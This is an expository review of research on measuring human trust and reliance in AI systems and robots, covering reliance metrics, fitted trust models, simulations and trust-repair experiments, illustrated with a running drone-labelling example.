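Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition confuses the difficulty of knowing how often the machine is right with the difficulty of deciding well about a particular case. The definition also treats every mistake alike, whether the person and the machine were almost equally likely to be right or one was much more likely than the other.

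In the example of the drone in fog, an operator who made the best possible choices with the information she had would still score well below 100% on both ratios. Suppose she and the drone each label 100 photographs taken in clear weather and 100 taken in fog, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 of the clear-weather photographs, with the drone right on 27 of those, and on 50 of the fog photographs, with the drone right on 15. If she can judge the drone only by the weather, she should follow it in clear weather and rely on her own judgment in fog. Her relative AI reliance would then be 64% and her relative self-reliance 83%.

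Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the machine, and use four scores:

- *R*₀, the better of always following the machine and always following the person. Here both give 140 right labels out of 200.
- *R*, the best score from choosing case by case. Here it is 160.
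- *R*ₘ, the best score available to someone with this person's reliance level.
- *B*, the score this person actually achieved.

They then divide the person's shortfall into two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Two operators can end up with the same score for opposite reasons:

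| Operator | Disagreements in which she follows the drone | *R*ₘ | *B* | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the drone at random | 34 of 84 | 160 | 140 | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows the drone | 84 of 84 | 140 | 140 | 1 | 0 |

The operator who follows the drone at random follows it exactly as often as she should, but she doesn't take the weather into account. A note about fog might help her, but a warning that she trusts the drone too much would not.

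Guo and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the wrong recommendations.

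That conclusion depends on how well researchers can estimate the ideal score. When every question is different, fitting a benchmark to the results can amount to picking the right adviser for each question in hindsight, which inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used such a benchmark for their main figures, but they report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that grouped similar questions.

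### What good reliance says about trust

Even when a person relies on a system perfectly, her choices show only roughly how accurate she believes it is. The operator who is 70% accurate makes the best choices as long as she thinks the drone is more accurate than she is in clear weather and less accurate in fog. She would make the same decisions whether she expected the drone to be 90% accurate in clear weather and 50% in fog, which is correct, or 71% and 5%.

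Reliance can also change while trust ratings stay nearly the same. In the hotel experiment, the explanations raised relative AI reliance by 9 points, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them. One of the four trust items asked whether the AI would keep the participant's best interests in mind, which has little to do with recognising a fake review. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

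These measures are therefore useful for testing whether a model predicts good decisions, but not whether it describes trust correctly. Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies use fixed reliance measures and rarely examine how reliance develops over time. Testing a dynamic model requires the two ratios or the two losses for successive blocks of work, with enough disagreements in each block to give a stable figure. In the weather example, the operator and the drone disagree on 84 of 200 photographs, but if both were 95% accurate and their errors independent, they would disagree on only about 19.

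### Integrity and benevolence

Tielman and colleagues distinguish qualities that researchers can measure through performance, such as accuracy and robustness, from those that are harder to measure objectively, such as fairness and accountability. Researchers have no agreed way to score a machine's integrity or benevolence, two of the three qualities in the 1995 trust model, so the second term of the formula is missing for both.

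Researchers could compare integrity with trust by treating trust as a belief that the other party will keep to an agreement, which Tielman and colleagues discuss as contractual trust. Suppose the drone is supposed to flag every label in which its confidence is below 80%. An engineer can count how often it does so, and a researcher can ask the operator how often she thinks it does. If the drone flags 60% of these labels and she says 90%, she overtrusts it by 30 percentage points on that rule. Lee and See's version of integrity for machines would add a check on whether the drone's methods suit the task. But the operator may also care about principles outside the agreement, which the count would not cover.

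Benevolence is harder to measure because it can depend on who is trusting. If the drone's software reports each operator's checking speed to her manager, the manager may find it helpful while the operator sees it as against her interests. Tielman and colleagues accept that trustworthiness may in this way be more than an objective property of the trusted party. A researcher would then need a separate benevolence score for each person who deals with the drone. Lee and See's counterpart for machines is purpose, which is whether people use the machine as its designers intended. Purpose is easier to check, but a drone used as intended could still be bad for the operator.

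Until someone settles how to weight the three qualities, researchers should report a separate gap for each one they can score. An operator who overrates the drone's ability by 20 points and underrates its integrity by 20 has an average gap of zero, but both ratings need correcting.

### Machines that change during a study

Many experiments fix the machine's accuracy in advance. In real use, software updates can change it, and some systems learn as they work. Suppose an operator expects a drone to be 85% accurate when it is 70% accurate, and an update then raises its accuracy to 90%. Her miscalibration goes from +15 to −5 percentage points, although her expectation hasn't changed. A researcher who measured the drone's accuracy only on the first day would record 15 points of overtrust even after the update. One who plotted only the size of the gap would see it shrink and might conclude that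 the operator had learned.

A running average can also mislead. Fifty labels after the update, an accuracy estimate based on the last 100 labels will be only about 80%. An operator who noticed the improvement immediately and now expects 90% would appear to overtrust the drone by 10 points.

A better method is to save a copy of the software at regular intervals and later run every copy on the same set of labeled photographs. This shows how the drone changed, regardless of what it happened to photograph each week. The set must include the conditions the drone works in, since a good score on summer photographs is weak evidence of how well it will do in November fog. If the drone learns from the operator's corrections, its trustworthiness depends partly on the operator's, so a researcher has to measure both.

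### The operator's own trustworthiness

A mutual model has a second miscalibration, which is the drone's estimate of the operator's trustworthiness minus her actual trustworthiness. Tielman and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to check such an estimate against the truth, because a human's trustworthiness is hard to measure or even to define. What counts as trustworthy depends on the situation, since some tasks need speed and others precision. Some actions happen out of sight or make sense only later, and a single action rarely reveals integrity or benevolence.

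This problem is part of a research agenda that Tielman and colleagues drew from three workshops in 2023 and 2024. The agenda covers people's trust in machines, artificial trust, and the trust of a whole team. Its questions include how a machine can recognise a person's trust, what evidence it should use to judge a person, and how it should tell that person its judgement, since saying it doesn't trust them could damage the working relationship. Tielman and colleagues also note that researchers have no method yet for comparing or combining a person's trust with a machine's, even when both have judged the same teammate from the same information.

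The missing ground truth is less of an obstacle to measuring the operator's ability, because a researcher can give her 100 photographs with known labels and count her errors, as with the drone. The operator may be more careful during a test than usual, but the researcher can mix the test photographs into her normal work. The main thing the researcher still can't measure is the operator's willingness to check a photograph when nobody is looking, or to admit that she skipped one.

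A gap of zero between trust and trustworthiness is also not necessarily the right target. Tielman and colleagues suggest that in morally sensitive situations it may be better for a machine to trust people slightly too much than too little. A designer who followed this advice would want the drone to slightly overestimate the operator's trustworthiness, so an evaluator who scored every overestimate as a fault would penalize the drone for working as intended.

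### Judging artificial trust by results

Because there is no ground truth, Tielman and colleagues suggest evaluating artificial trust by its consequences, such as whether people's reliance becomes more appropriate or the team divides its tasks well. They argue that a trust estimate is usually meant to improve teamwork rather than to model a person perfectly. They also doubt whether good behaviour always indicates a good trust model.

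An example shows why the doubt is justified. When the operator corrects a label, the drone can either accept her correction or send the photograph to a second analyst, who is right 80% of the time. The drone accepts if it estimates that she is right more than 80% of the time. Her corrections are right 95% of the time in the morning, but only 70% late at night, when she is tired.

| How the drone estimates her accuracy | Morning estimate | Morning result | Night estimate | Night result |
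|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 95% | 95% right | 70% | 80% right |
| Always 13 points too low | 82% | 95% right | 57% | 80% right |
| 99% for everyone | 99% | 95% right | 99% | 70% right |

In a study run only in the morning, all three estimates would look equally good, including the one that does not depend on the operator. Adding the night shift would show that the fixed estimate is worse, but would not separate the accurate estimate from the one that is 13 points too low. Those two lead to different decisions only if the operator's accuracy is between 80% and 93%, so the study would need such an operator to tell them apart. A good estimate can also look bad when judged by results. If the second analyst were right only 60% of the time, sending her the night photographs would be a mistake, but one caused by the drone's threshold rather than its estimate of the operator.

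Models of mutual calibration predict that calibrated trust improves teamwork. If researchers call the drone's trust calibrated whenever the team does well, they cannot test that prediction, because no result could contradict it. This may not matter much to an engineer who only wants the team to work well.

A stronger test would adapt a method already used on people, in which researchers script a machine's accuracy and see whether a person's trust follows it. An actor could play the operator, making corrections that are right 95% of the time in the first hour and 70% in the second, while researchers see whether the drone's estimate follows. The actor could also claim, at a set rate, to have checked photographs she never opened, which would give researchers a known value for one aspect of integrity. A drone that passed might still misjudge real operators, whose accuracy declines less regularly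 than the actor's, so researchers would also need to test its estimates against the known photographs in an ordinary operator's work.

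## Mathematical models fitted to trust data

Researchers can look for an equation that predicts each of an operator's trust ratings from a record of what the machine did. They adjust the equation's constants until its predictions come as close as possible to the ratings. A close fit shows that the equation could describe the operator's trust. To show that it describes her trust better than other equations do, they need data for which the equations predict different ratings.

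### Trust that carries over from one trial to the next

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray used:

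trust(*t*) = φ₁ × trust(*t* − 1) + A₁ × [performance(*t*) + φ₂ × performance(*t* − 1)] + A₂ × [fault(*t*) + φ₃ × fault(*t* − 1)] + noise(*t*)

Performance is the plant's output divided by its input, and the fault term records whether something broke. The constant φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points, then 1.6 points of that loss remain after one trial without faults, and about 1 point remains after three. The constant φ₃ also lets a fault directly affect trust on the next trial. An earlier version of the model used only the current trial, so it predicted that trust would recover completely on the first trial without a fault.

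Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody tested the assumption that trust is a simple weighted sum. They also object that the equation is tied to the experiment, because it needs that plant's measures of performance and faults. To use it for the drone, a researcher would first have to decide whether to count every wrong label as a fault or only those the operator noticed.

Gao and Lee's 2006 model has a simpler equation for trust:

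trust(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × trust(*n* − 1) + *s* × perceived capability(*n*) + noise(*n*)

If *s* is 0.1 and perceived capability is the latest outcome, this is the updating rule from the first section with some noise added. Gao and Lee added a matching equation for the operator's self-confidence. Her preference for using the machine is her trust minus her self-confidence, so an operator with a trust of 70 and a self-confidence of 80 would rather label the photographs herself. This makes the model easier to refute, because its predictions must match her reliance as well as her trust.

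### Counting successes and failures

Bayesian models estimate trust from uncertain evidence. In OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, the operator's trust is a hidden state, and the software updates the probability of each level of trust from the robot's performance and the operator's actions. Suppose the software starts with equal probabilities for high and low trust, and its model gives the operator a 10% chance of intervening if her trust is high and a 40% chance if it is low. When she intervenes, the probability of high trust drops from 50% to 20%. The estimate depends on the 10% and 40% figures being accurate, and they would be wrong on a day when she was too busy to intervene.

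Guo and Yang's Beta model uses two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to *b*. Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*.

| After | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
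| One wrong label | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Five right labels | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |

Each new label matters less as the totals grow, so trust changes less with experience. Even with equal weights, a failure can change trust more than a success does. If both weights were 1, the first wrong label would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.73, while a right one would raise it only to 0.82. Observing that trust falls faster than it rises is therefore not enough to conclude that the operator gives failures extra weight.

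Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the Beta model to trust ratings from 130 people. Participants looked for a human figure in drone photographs while keeping a drifting circle on target. An automated detector, scripted to be right on 62% to 70% of trials, announced "Danger" or "Clear". After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it on a scale from 0 to 1.

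To predict one person's ratings, Chung and Yang initially estimated the model's constants from the other 129 people's data, then adjusted them after every trial using that person's own ratings. The root mean square error was small, at 0.078. But trust ratings given a few seconds apart are usually similar, so a rule that repeated each person's last rating might also do well. Comparing the two would show how much the record of the detector's successes and failures improves the prediction.

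### Trust as a memory of similar cases

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, did without a special equation for trust. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, in which each experience leaves a memory of the situation, the choice and the outcome. How easily a memory comes to mind is its activation:

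activation = log(sum of *t*⁻⁰·⁵ over all past occurrences) + noise

Here *t* is the time since each occurrence. If time is measured in trials, an occurrence from one trial ago adds 1 to the sum, one from four trials ago adds 0.5, and one from a hundred trials ago adds 0.1. The model estimates the machine's reliability by averaging the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to memories that are active and resemble the present case.

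Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with data from 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, people chose between an automated assistant that answered instantly and was scripted to be right 70% of the time, and a "Commander" who was always right but took five seconds. The display showed the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors behind it, or both, as text or as a graphic.

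| Information shown | People's rating of the assistant | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 75% | 77% |
| Number of sensors only | 74% | 80% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% |

The model's estimates miss people's average ratings by 2.8 points on average, hardly better than the 3.3 points from answering 78% every time. Its more impressive result is that it overestimates the 70% assistant much as people do. This is probably because it mostly chooses the assistant when the displayed information looks good, so its memory contains an unusually successful sample. The people in the experiment may have overrated the assistant for the same reason.

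Lebiere and colleagues left the model's constants at their standard values instead of adjusting them to the ratings, which makes the agreement more convincing. But they had used the same human data to develop the model, so the comparison did not test it on new people. In three of the four conditions, the simulated people's estimates varied only about half as much as the real people's ratings.

### Separate equations for good and bad performance

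The Lee and Moray equation uses the same constants whether the machine is doing well or badly. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, let the constants switch between the two:

trust(*k* + 1) = *A* × trust(*k*) + *B* × performance(*k*) + *G*

Performance is the recent success rate minus a long-run rate, so it measures whether the machine is doing better or worse than usual. The model uses one set of *A*, *B* and *G* when performance is below zero and another when it is zero or above. The full model has four more modes whose only purpose is to keep trust between 0% and 100%.

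In their experiment, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. Each report moved the recorded trust by 5 percentage points. Williams and colleagues fitted the constants to data from the first full session and predicted trust in the second, using constants for each individual, for groups of similar people, and for everyone together. Adding a second step of memory made almost no difference to the predictions made with individual constants.

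The three group models had lower worst-case errors than the single model for everyone, and two of them also did better than the individual models. Williams and colleagues attribute this second result to overfitting, meaning that the individual constants had captured quirks of the first session. That may be right, but the comparison favours the group models because it sets the largest error in each group against the largest error among all participants. The smallest group seems to have had only four people, and the largest of four errors will usually be smaller than the largest of about fifty, even if the model is no better. Comparing group and individual models on the same four people would avoid this problem.

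The constants for the people whom Williams and colleagues call pessimistic are also hard to interpret. *B* is negative in both modes for this group, so finding survivors faster than usual directly lowers their predicted trust. These people may have reacted this way, but a steady drift in trust during the session could also have distorted the constants.

The three recent models passed tests of different difficulty, and none of the tests used a new task.

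| Model | What it had to predict | Result | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, in Chung and Yang | Each person's trust ratings | Typical error of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Only the first guess came from other people |
| Memory model, in Lebiere and colleagues | Average reliability ratings in four conditions | Errors of 1 to 6 points out of 100 | No |
| Switched model, in Williams and colleagues | The same people's second session | Lower worst-case errors with group constants than with one set for everyone | No |

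### Two equations that fit the same ratings

In the Beta example, the operator's trust went from 0.80 to 0.62 after a wrong label and then to 0.72 after five right ones. Her trust might instead follow a rival rule, in which each right label closes about 6.3% of the remaining distance to full trust. If the rival rule also starts at 0.62 after the error, it also reaches 0.72 after five right labels, and the two predictions never differ by more than half a percentage point along the way. The typical error in Chung and Yang's study was nearly 8 points, so no realistic set of ratings from these six labels could show which rule she follows.

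The two rules' predictions diverge slowly if the drone keeps being right. After 20 more correct labels, the Beta model predicts a trust of about 0.87 and the rival about 0.92, a gap still smaller than the typical error for a single rating. Averaging many ratings would reduce that error, but by less than if the errors were independent, because someone who rates the drone a little too high on one trial will often do the same on the next.

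Changing the order of events works better. Suppose that under the rival model, every failure lowers current trust by 23%, as the first one does. Two operators start with trust at 0.80, and each sees three wrong and seven right labels, in opposite orders.

| Order | Beta model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels first | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Wrong labels last | 0.58 | 0.40 |

In the Beta model, trust depends only on the totals, so both operators end with the same trust. Under the rival rule, recent events matter more, and the operators end 20 points apart. Ten well-chosen labels therefore distinguish the rules better than 26 labels with a single early error. The memory model would also give recent errors more weight, but the influence of old events fades more slowly in it than under the rival rule. Distinguishing those two would require a longer gap between the errors and the final rating.

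Before comparing models, researchers should check whether they can estimate the constants. In a parameter recovery test, they choose the constants, simulate ratings with realistic noise, fit the model to those ratings and see whether they get the same constants back. With only one wrong label, the Beta model would often fail this test. The true failure weight is 3, but even if researchers knew the starting totals exactly, they would estimate 4.4 from a rating 6 points too low after the error and 1.9 from one 6 points too high.

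In the Beta model, multiplying both starting totals and both weights by ten leaves predicted trust unchanged after every label. The average path therefore identifies only the ratios between the constants, however many labels there are. Chung and Yang's version avoids this problem by also using the scatter of the ratings, since larger totals imply that ratings stay closer to the predicted value. But a person who moves the slider unsteadily may then appear to have little past experience with machines.

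Common methods of model comparison reward a close fit and penalise extra adjustable constants, which let an equation follow random variation in the ratings. This penalty would not help separate the Beta model from its rival, because each has three constants that affect the predicted path of trust (for the Beta model, these are ratios).

Held-out prediction is a more direct test. Researchers fit both equations to one part of the data and predict the rest, and what the result shows depends on which part they hold out. Predicting the operator's next rating is easy because it resembles her last one. Predicting her whole next session is harder, as Williams and colleagues found with their individual models. Predicting a new operator's session with a different machine would be the best evidence that the equation describes trust in general, but none of the three recent models has passed that test.

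### An averaging rule for advice

A model can also describe how people use advice at a given moment, without describing how their trust changes. Love and colleagues compared three rules for how far people in their colour-judging experiment moved towards the program's advice:

- *Averaging.* The shift is a fixed share of the distance to the advice.
- *Self-doubt.* The shift grows with the square of the distance, so distant advice has more influence.
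- *Agent doubt.* The shift grows with the square root of the distance, so distant advice has less influence.

Each rule has one adjustable constant, so none has more freedom than the others. Averaging was the best rule for 63 people in the first phase and for 50 in the last. This result is useful for building larger models, because a single number, the share, can summarise much of how a person uses advice. But the share changed when the advice got worse, and the averaging rule does not predict by how much. Researchers still need something like the Beta model to predict that change.

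Love and colleagues also found that people gave advice less weight on the first trial with poor advice, before they had seen how wrong it was. The average weight fell to 0.50, from 0.59 on the trial before. Equations based only on past outcomes would miss this drop. It was barely significant, and a Bayesian test gave almost no evidence either way. If the drop is real, people judge advice partly by how plausible it looks, so models should include how much the person and the advice disagree, along with the outcome.

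### Whether people fall into types

If people's trust follows different rules, a single equation fitted to everyone may not describe any of them. For example, if ten operators each lose trust suddenly but at different times, their average trust falls gradually. A researcher who fitted only the average would conclude that trust erodes slowly. Several research teams have therefore grouped people by how their trust changed over time.

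Chung and Yang grouped their participants by average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and by the Beta model's error in predicting their ratings. They classed 91 people as Bayesian decision makers (typical error 0.057), 25 as disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low (0.064), and 14 as oscillators, whose ratings swung widely (0.243). The low error for the Bayesian decision makers is weak evidence for the model, because low error was one of the criteria for placing people in that group.

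Earlier experiments with more reliable machines had found the same three types, and Chung and Yang found all three at every level of reliability. The researchers had sorted people only by their ratings, yet disbelievers followed the detector without looking at the photographs on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group. This difference in behavior is good evidence that the disbelievers' ratings reflected something real.

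The evidence for oscillators is weaker. They followed the detector without looking on 40% of trials, almost as often as the Bayesian group. With the average of their fitted constants, the Beta model predicts that trust stays near 0.52 throughout the session, and their swings are modeled as random scatter. Their trust may follow some other rule, or they may have used the slider carelessly.

Williams and colleagues also found three groups, but they sorted people by how quickly trust changed after good and bad performance. About 59% gained and lost trust at similar speeds, 33% lost it faster, and 8% gained it faster. Chung and Yang cite two other teams that each found two types. Chung and Yang used the same clustering method as Williams and colleagues, which divides people into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if they vary smoothly. Williams and colleagues stopped at three because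 a fourth group would have contained only one person.

Types would be more convincing if the same person belonged to the same type on different occasions. The results of Love and colleagues allow a rough check of this for advice-taking. Averaging best described 36 of their 89 participants in both the first and the last phase. We would expect about 35 if each person's rule in the last phase were unrelated to their rule in the first. Self-doubt best described 4 participants in both phases, and we would expect about 4. So knowing which rule fitted someone best at the start did not help predict which would fit best at the end. People may have changed their habits, or each phase may have had too few trials to classify them correctly. Chung and Yang's participants took a break halfway through, so a similar check would be to classify each person's two halves separately.

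Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from a questionnaire given beforehand. Seven of 28 characteristics differed between the types, including neuroticism and expectations of the machine. A decision tree using those seven was right 70% of the time. Guessing that everyone was Bayesian would also be right for 70% of the participants, but the tree identified some disbelievers and oscillators, which that guess would miss. Chung and Yang chose the seven characteristics using data from all 130 people, including those on whom they later tested the tree, so it may be less accurate for new people.

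### Simulated teams as evidence

Lebiere and colleagues used their memory model to simulate an attacker who makes the automated assistant fail more often. When the extra failures all came in the first third of the session, the simulated people used the assistant less than when the same number were spread throughout. At the end, however, they rated its reliability at 81% to 83%, slightly higher than without an attack. The model therefore predicts that early failures can reduce reliance without lowering later ratings. This prediction would be a good test of the model, because a simpler rule would probably predict that ratings and reliance fall together.

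*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* compares its simulated results with Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of what affects trust in robots. The simulation varied eight factors, such as the robot's reliability and the person's expertise, and measured how strongly each correlated with trust. For four of the eight, the correlation fell within the meta-analysis's 95% confidence interval. The reported rank correlation between the simulated and real effects is 0.833, so effects that were stronger in real studies also tended to be stronger in the simulation.

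This is weaker support than it seems. The eight comparisons use only five separate estimates from the meta-analysis, because its single estimate for robot attributes was the benchmark for transparency, warmth and communication, and another estimate was the benchmark for two human characteristics. Recalculating the rank correlation from the published values, with tied ranks averaged, gives about 0.79. The simulation's rates of trust gain and loss were also based partly on the same meta-analysis, so the comparison was not an independent test.

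Even a perfect match would not have validated how trust changes over time. For example, three simulated teams could have drones that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. In one version of the model, trust reaches 50, 70 and 90 within ten labels. In a second version it takes a thousand labels, and in a third it stops at 30, 50 and 70. Final trust correlates perfectly with reliability in all three versions, even though every team in the third undertrusts its drone by 20 points. The correlation therefore cannot show how fast trust changed or whether it ended up calibrated.

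The simulated paths give reason for doubt. In one scenario, people's trust in robots that were 40% reliable started at 70 and rose to 73 after about 33 simulated hours. In another, trust in robots that were 90% reliable started at 20 and reached only 38. The final trust levels largely reflect the starting levels, which helps explain why the highest trust in these simulations coincided with the worst performance.

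The paper's check on whether trust falls faster than it rises has a similar problem. Total losses of trust were 0.31 times total gains, far from the 1.50 the paper cites from the meta-analysis. The paper interprets the difference as a discovery about when the asymmetry appears, but this ratio mainly depends on whether trust rose or fell overall. If trust returns to its starting point, the two totals are equal, however sudden the losses and slow the gains. A value of 0.31 means that trust rose overall. To compare the simulation with people on this point, a researcher would need to measure how far trust moves after a single success and a single failure. The paper acknowledges that it cannot fully validate how trust changes over time, because laboratory studies usually report trust at only a few moments.

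Language models offer another way to simulate people. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had five small language models play the members of a team and compared their conversations with those of real players on the same kind of mission. All five produced conversations that were too positive, and giving them a real team's chat log as an example only partly helped one of them. Newer models may imitate teams better, but they would need the same comparison with people, which for a trust model would have to include how trust changes after a failure.

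### The machine as an input

The Beta model takes the machine's successes and failures as given. This assumption held in Chung and Yang's experiment, where the detector's failures followed a random order set in advance, whatever the participant did. The design is good for learning how trust responds to performance, but it cannot show whether the machine responds to the person. The assistant in Lebiere and colleagues' experiment did not adapt either, although people's choices affected which of its answers they learned about.

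Williams and colleagues came a little closer. Their participants chose how widely the robots should spread out, and a narrow formation found survivors more reliably but covered less ground. A person's trust could therefore affect the robots' performance, which could then affect trust. However, the robots followed the chosen setting and did not adjust to the person's trust. The loop between trust and performance also makes the constants harder to interpret. If trusting people tend to choose wide formations that find fewer survivors, high trust will go together with poor performance, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that poor performance raises trust.

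The equations also leave out other influences. The Beta model treats false alarms and missed threats as the same kind of failure, although people may react to them differently. In Chung and Yang's least reliable condition, 36 of the detector's 38 errors were false alarms, so the failure weight fitted there almost entirely reflects false alarms. None of the three recent models has a term for the machine's integrity or benevolence, and they represent the goodwill in the theory of relationship equity at most as a record of past performance.

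A mutual model needs a second equation, for how the machine's behaviour depends on the person. If an engineer wrote the machine's software, that equation may be known exactly, but errors in the person's equation then matter more, because the machine acts on its estimates. Some planning software already uses a trust model to choose a robot's actions. Suppose the drone warns the operator whenever it estimates her trust at more than 0.90. After the 26 labels in the earlier example, a drone using the Beta model would estimate 0.87 and stay silent, while one using the rival rule would estimate 0.92 and warn her. Her experiences with the two drones would then differ, even though both equations had fitted her first ratings equally well.

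## Experiments on building, losing and repairing trust

An equation that fits ordinary trust ratings may still wrongly predict trust after a serious failure. To study failures, researchers let trust form, make the machine fail and measure how far trust recovers. In *Trust Development and Repair in Human-Robot Teams*, de Visser, Pak and Neerincx (2017) called for more such work and named model validation and mutual calibration among the problems to address. Experimenters have since learned a good deal about how trust falls, but less about whether it ends up at the right level.

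### When the failure comes and when researchers ask

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, gave people demanding tasks with a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in the session. The drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched autonomy modes. In a regression analysis, however, trust was more strongly associated with people's own actions than with the robot's performance. If this holds for the drone, an operator who has worked well all day might rate it highly whatever it did, and a model whose only input is the drone's record would miss this. The regression can't show that people's actions caused their trust, though, because people who trust a robot may also handle it differently.

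*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) found that ratings taken after a run can hide the trust people lose through early failures. Suppose an operator's trust starts at 80, falls to 50 after an error in the fifth minute and climbs back to 75 by the thirtieth. A questionnaire at the end would show a loss of 5 points. If the same error came in the twenty-ninth minute, the questionnaire might show a loss of 30, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that late errors do six times as much damage.

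Desai and colleagues found that trust has inertia, so a rating taken seconds after an event may not yet show the event's full effect. Studies of trust repair therefore need both prompt and later ratings.

### An apology from a drone that missed the danger

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 military personnel videos of two house searches, recorded in virtual reality from the searcher's point of view. A small drone flew ahead and gave scripted reports on whether each floor was safe. It gave a correct warning on the first floor. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. Half the participants heard the drone apologize and attribute the error to a faulty camera, while the other half heard no apology or explanation.

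Participants rated the drone on eight statements, using a scale from 1 to 6, at three points in each search:

| Sample | Before the error | Straight after it | After the drone's next advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The changes over time were large, with an eta-squared of 0.64 for civilians and 0.57 for the military. Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 after silence, so the apology added about 0.46 points (eta-squared 0.077). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.87, so the true benefit could range from negligible to substantial. Because the apology combined an explanation with an expression of regret, it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped.

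Trust recovered after silence even though participants had seen no new success, since they gave the last rating before learning whether the drone's third piece of advice was correct. Kox and colleagues suggest that the lack of further danger reassured people. It is also possible that participants were still startled when they gave the second rating, and that the shock then wore off.

The apology had no significant effect on the military participants. Some of them explained afterwards that soldiers will readily say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry". This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving soldiers an apology that says "I was wrong". But Kox and colleagues analysed the two samples separately, and a significant result in only one does not establish that they differ. Participants in both samples watched a recording and made no decisions, so they risked nothing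 by trusting the drone.

### Separating repair from recovery

To show that an apology repairs trust, researchers need groups with and without a violation, and each of these with and without a repair act. They also need trust ratings at the start and again some time later. In the following invented example, four groups of operators estimate how many of the drone's next 100 labels will be right. The first group receives an apology after a violation, and the third, which saw no violation, receives an equally polite note.

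| Group | Start | After the error (or the same wait) | After the message (or the same wait) | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, message | 80 | 55 | 72 | 70 |
| Error, no message | 80 | 55 | 63 | 70 |
| No error, message | 80 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| No error, no message | 80 | 80 | 82 | 82 |

Expectations rose by 17 points in the group that received an apology after the error and by 8 points in the group that heard nothing, so the apology added 9 points. A researcher who studied only the first group would attribute all 17 points to the apology. In the groups without an error, a polite message raised expectations by 2 points even though there was nothing to repair, which leaves 7 points for the repair itself. A week later, the two groups that saw the error had the same expectations, so the apology sped up the recovery without changing where it ended.

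The drone's later performance must also be the same in every group. If the apologetic drone got its next ten labels right while the silent one got two wrong, researchers would credit the apology for the effect of the better labels. Researchers can prevent this in the first comparison by collecting ratings before participants know how the drone did next, as Kox and colleagues did. Researchers should then show every group the same sequence of right and wrong labels before the follow-up.

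In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust at nine points during two construction tasks with scripted failures. In the first task, trust rose from 65.3 at the start to 76.5 after the robot succeeded and displayed a happy face. It fell to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face. Trust thus regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points it had lost, which the paper reports as a 44% repair.

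Some of those 8.6 points might have returned without an apology. The civilians in Kox's study regained a little over 40% as much trust after silence as after an apology. If the same proportion applied to the construction robot, the apology would account for about 5 of the 8.6 points.

### Repeated failures and the pooled evidence

Esterwood and Robert examined whether repairs keep working when a robot keeps failing. In their 2023 experiment, Innovation Toronto reported, 240 people worked with a robot co-worker. The researchers tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Robert told the University of Michigan that trust could not be fully restored after three violations and three repairs. However, *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that the next violation may have come before trust had time to recover. A follow-up after the robot had worked well for a while would help settle this.

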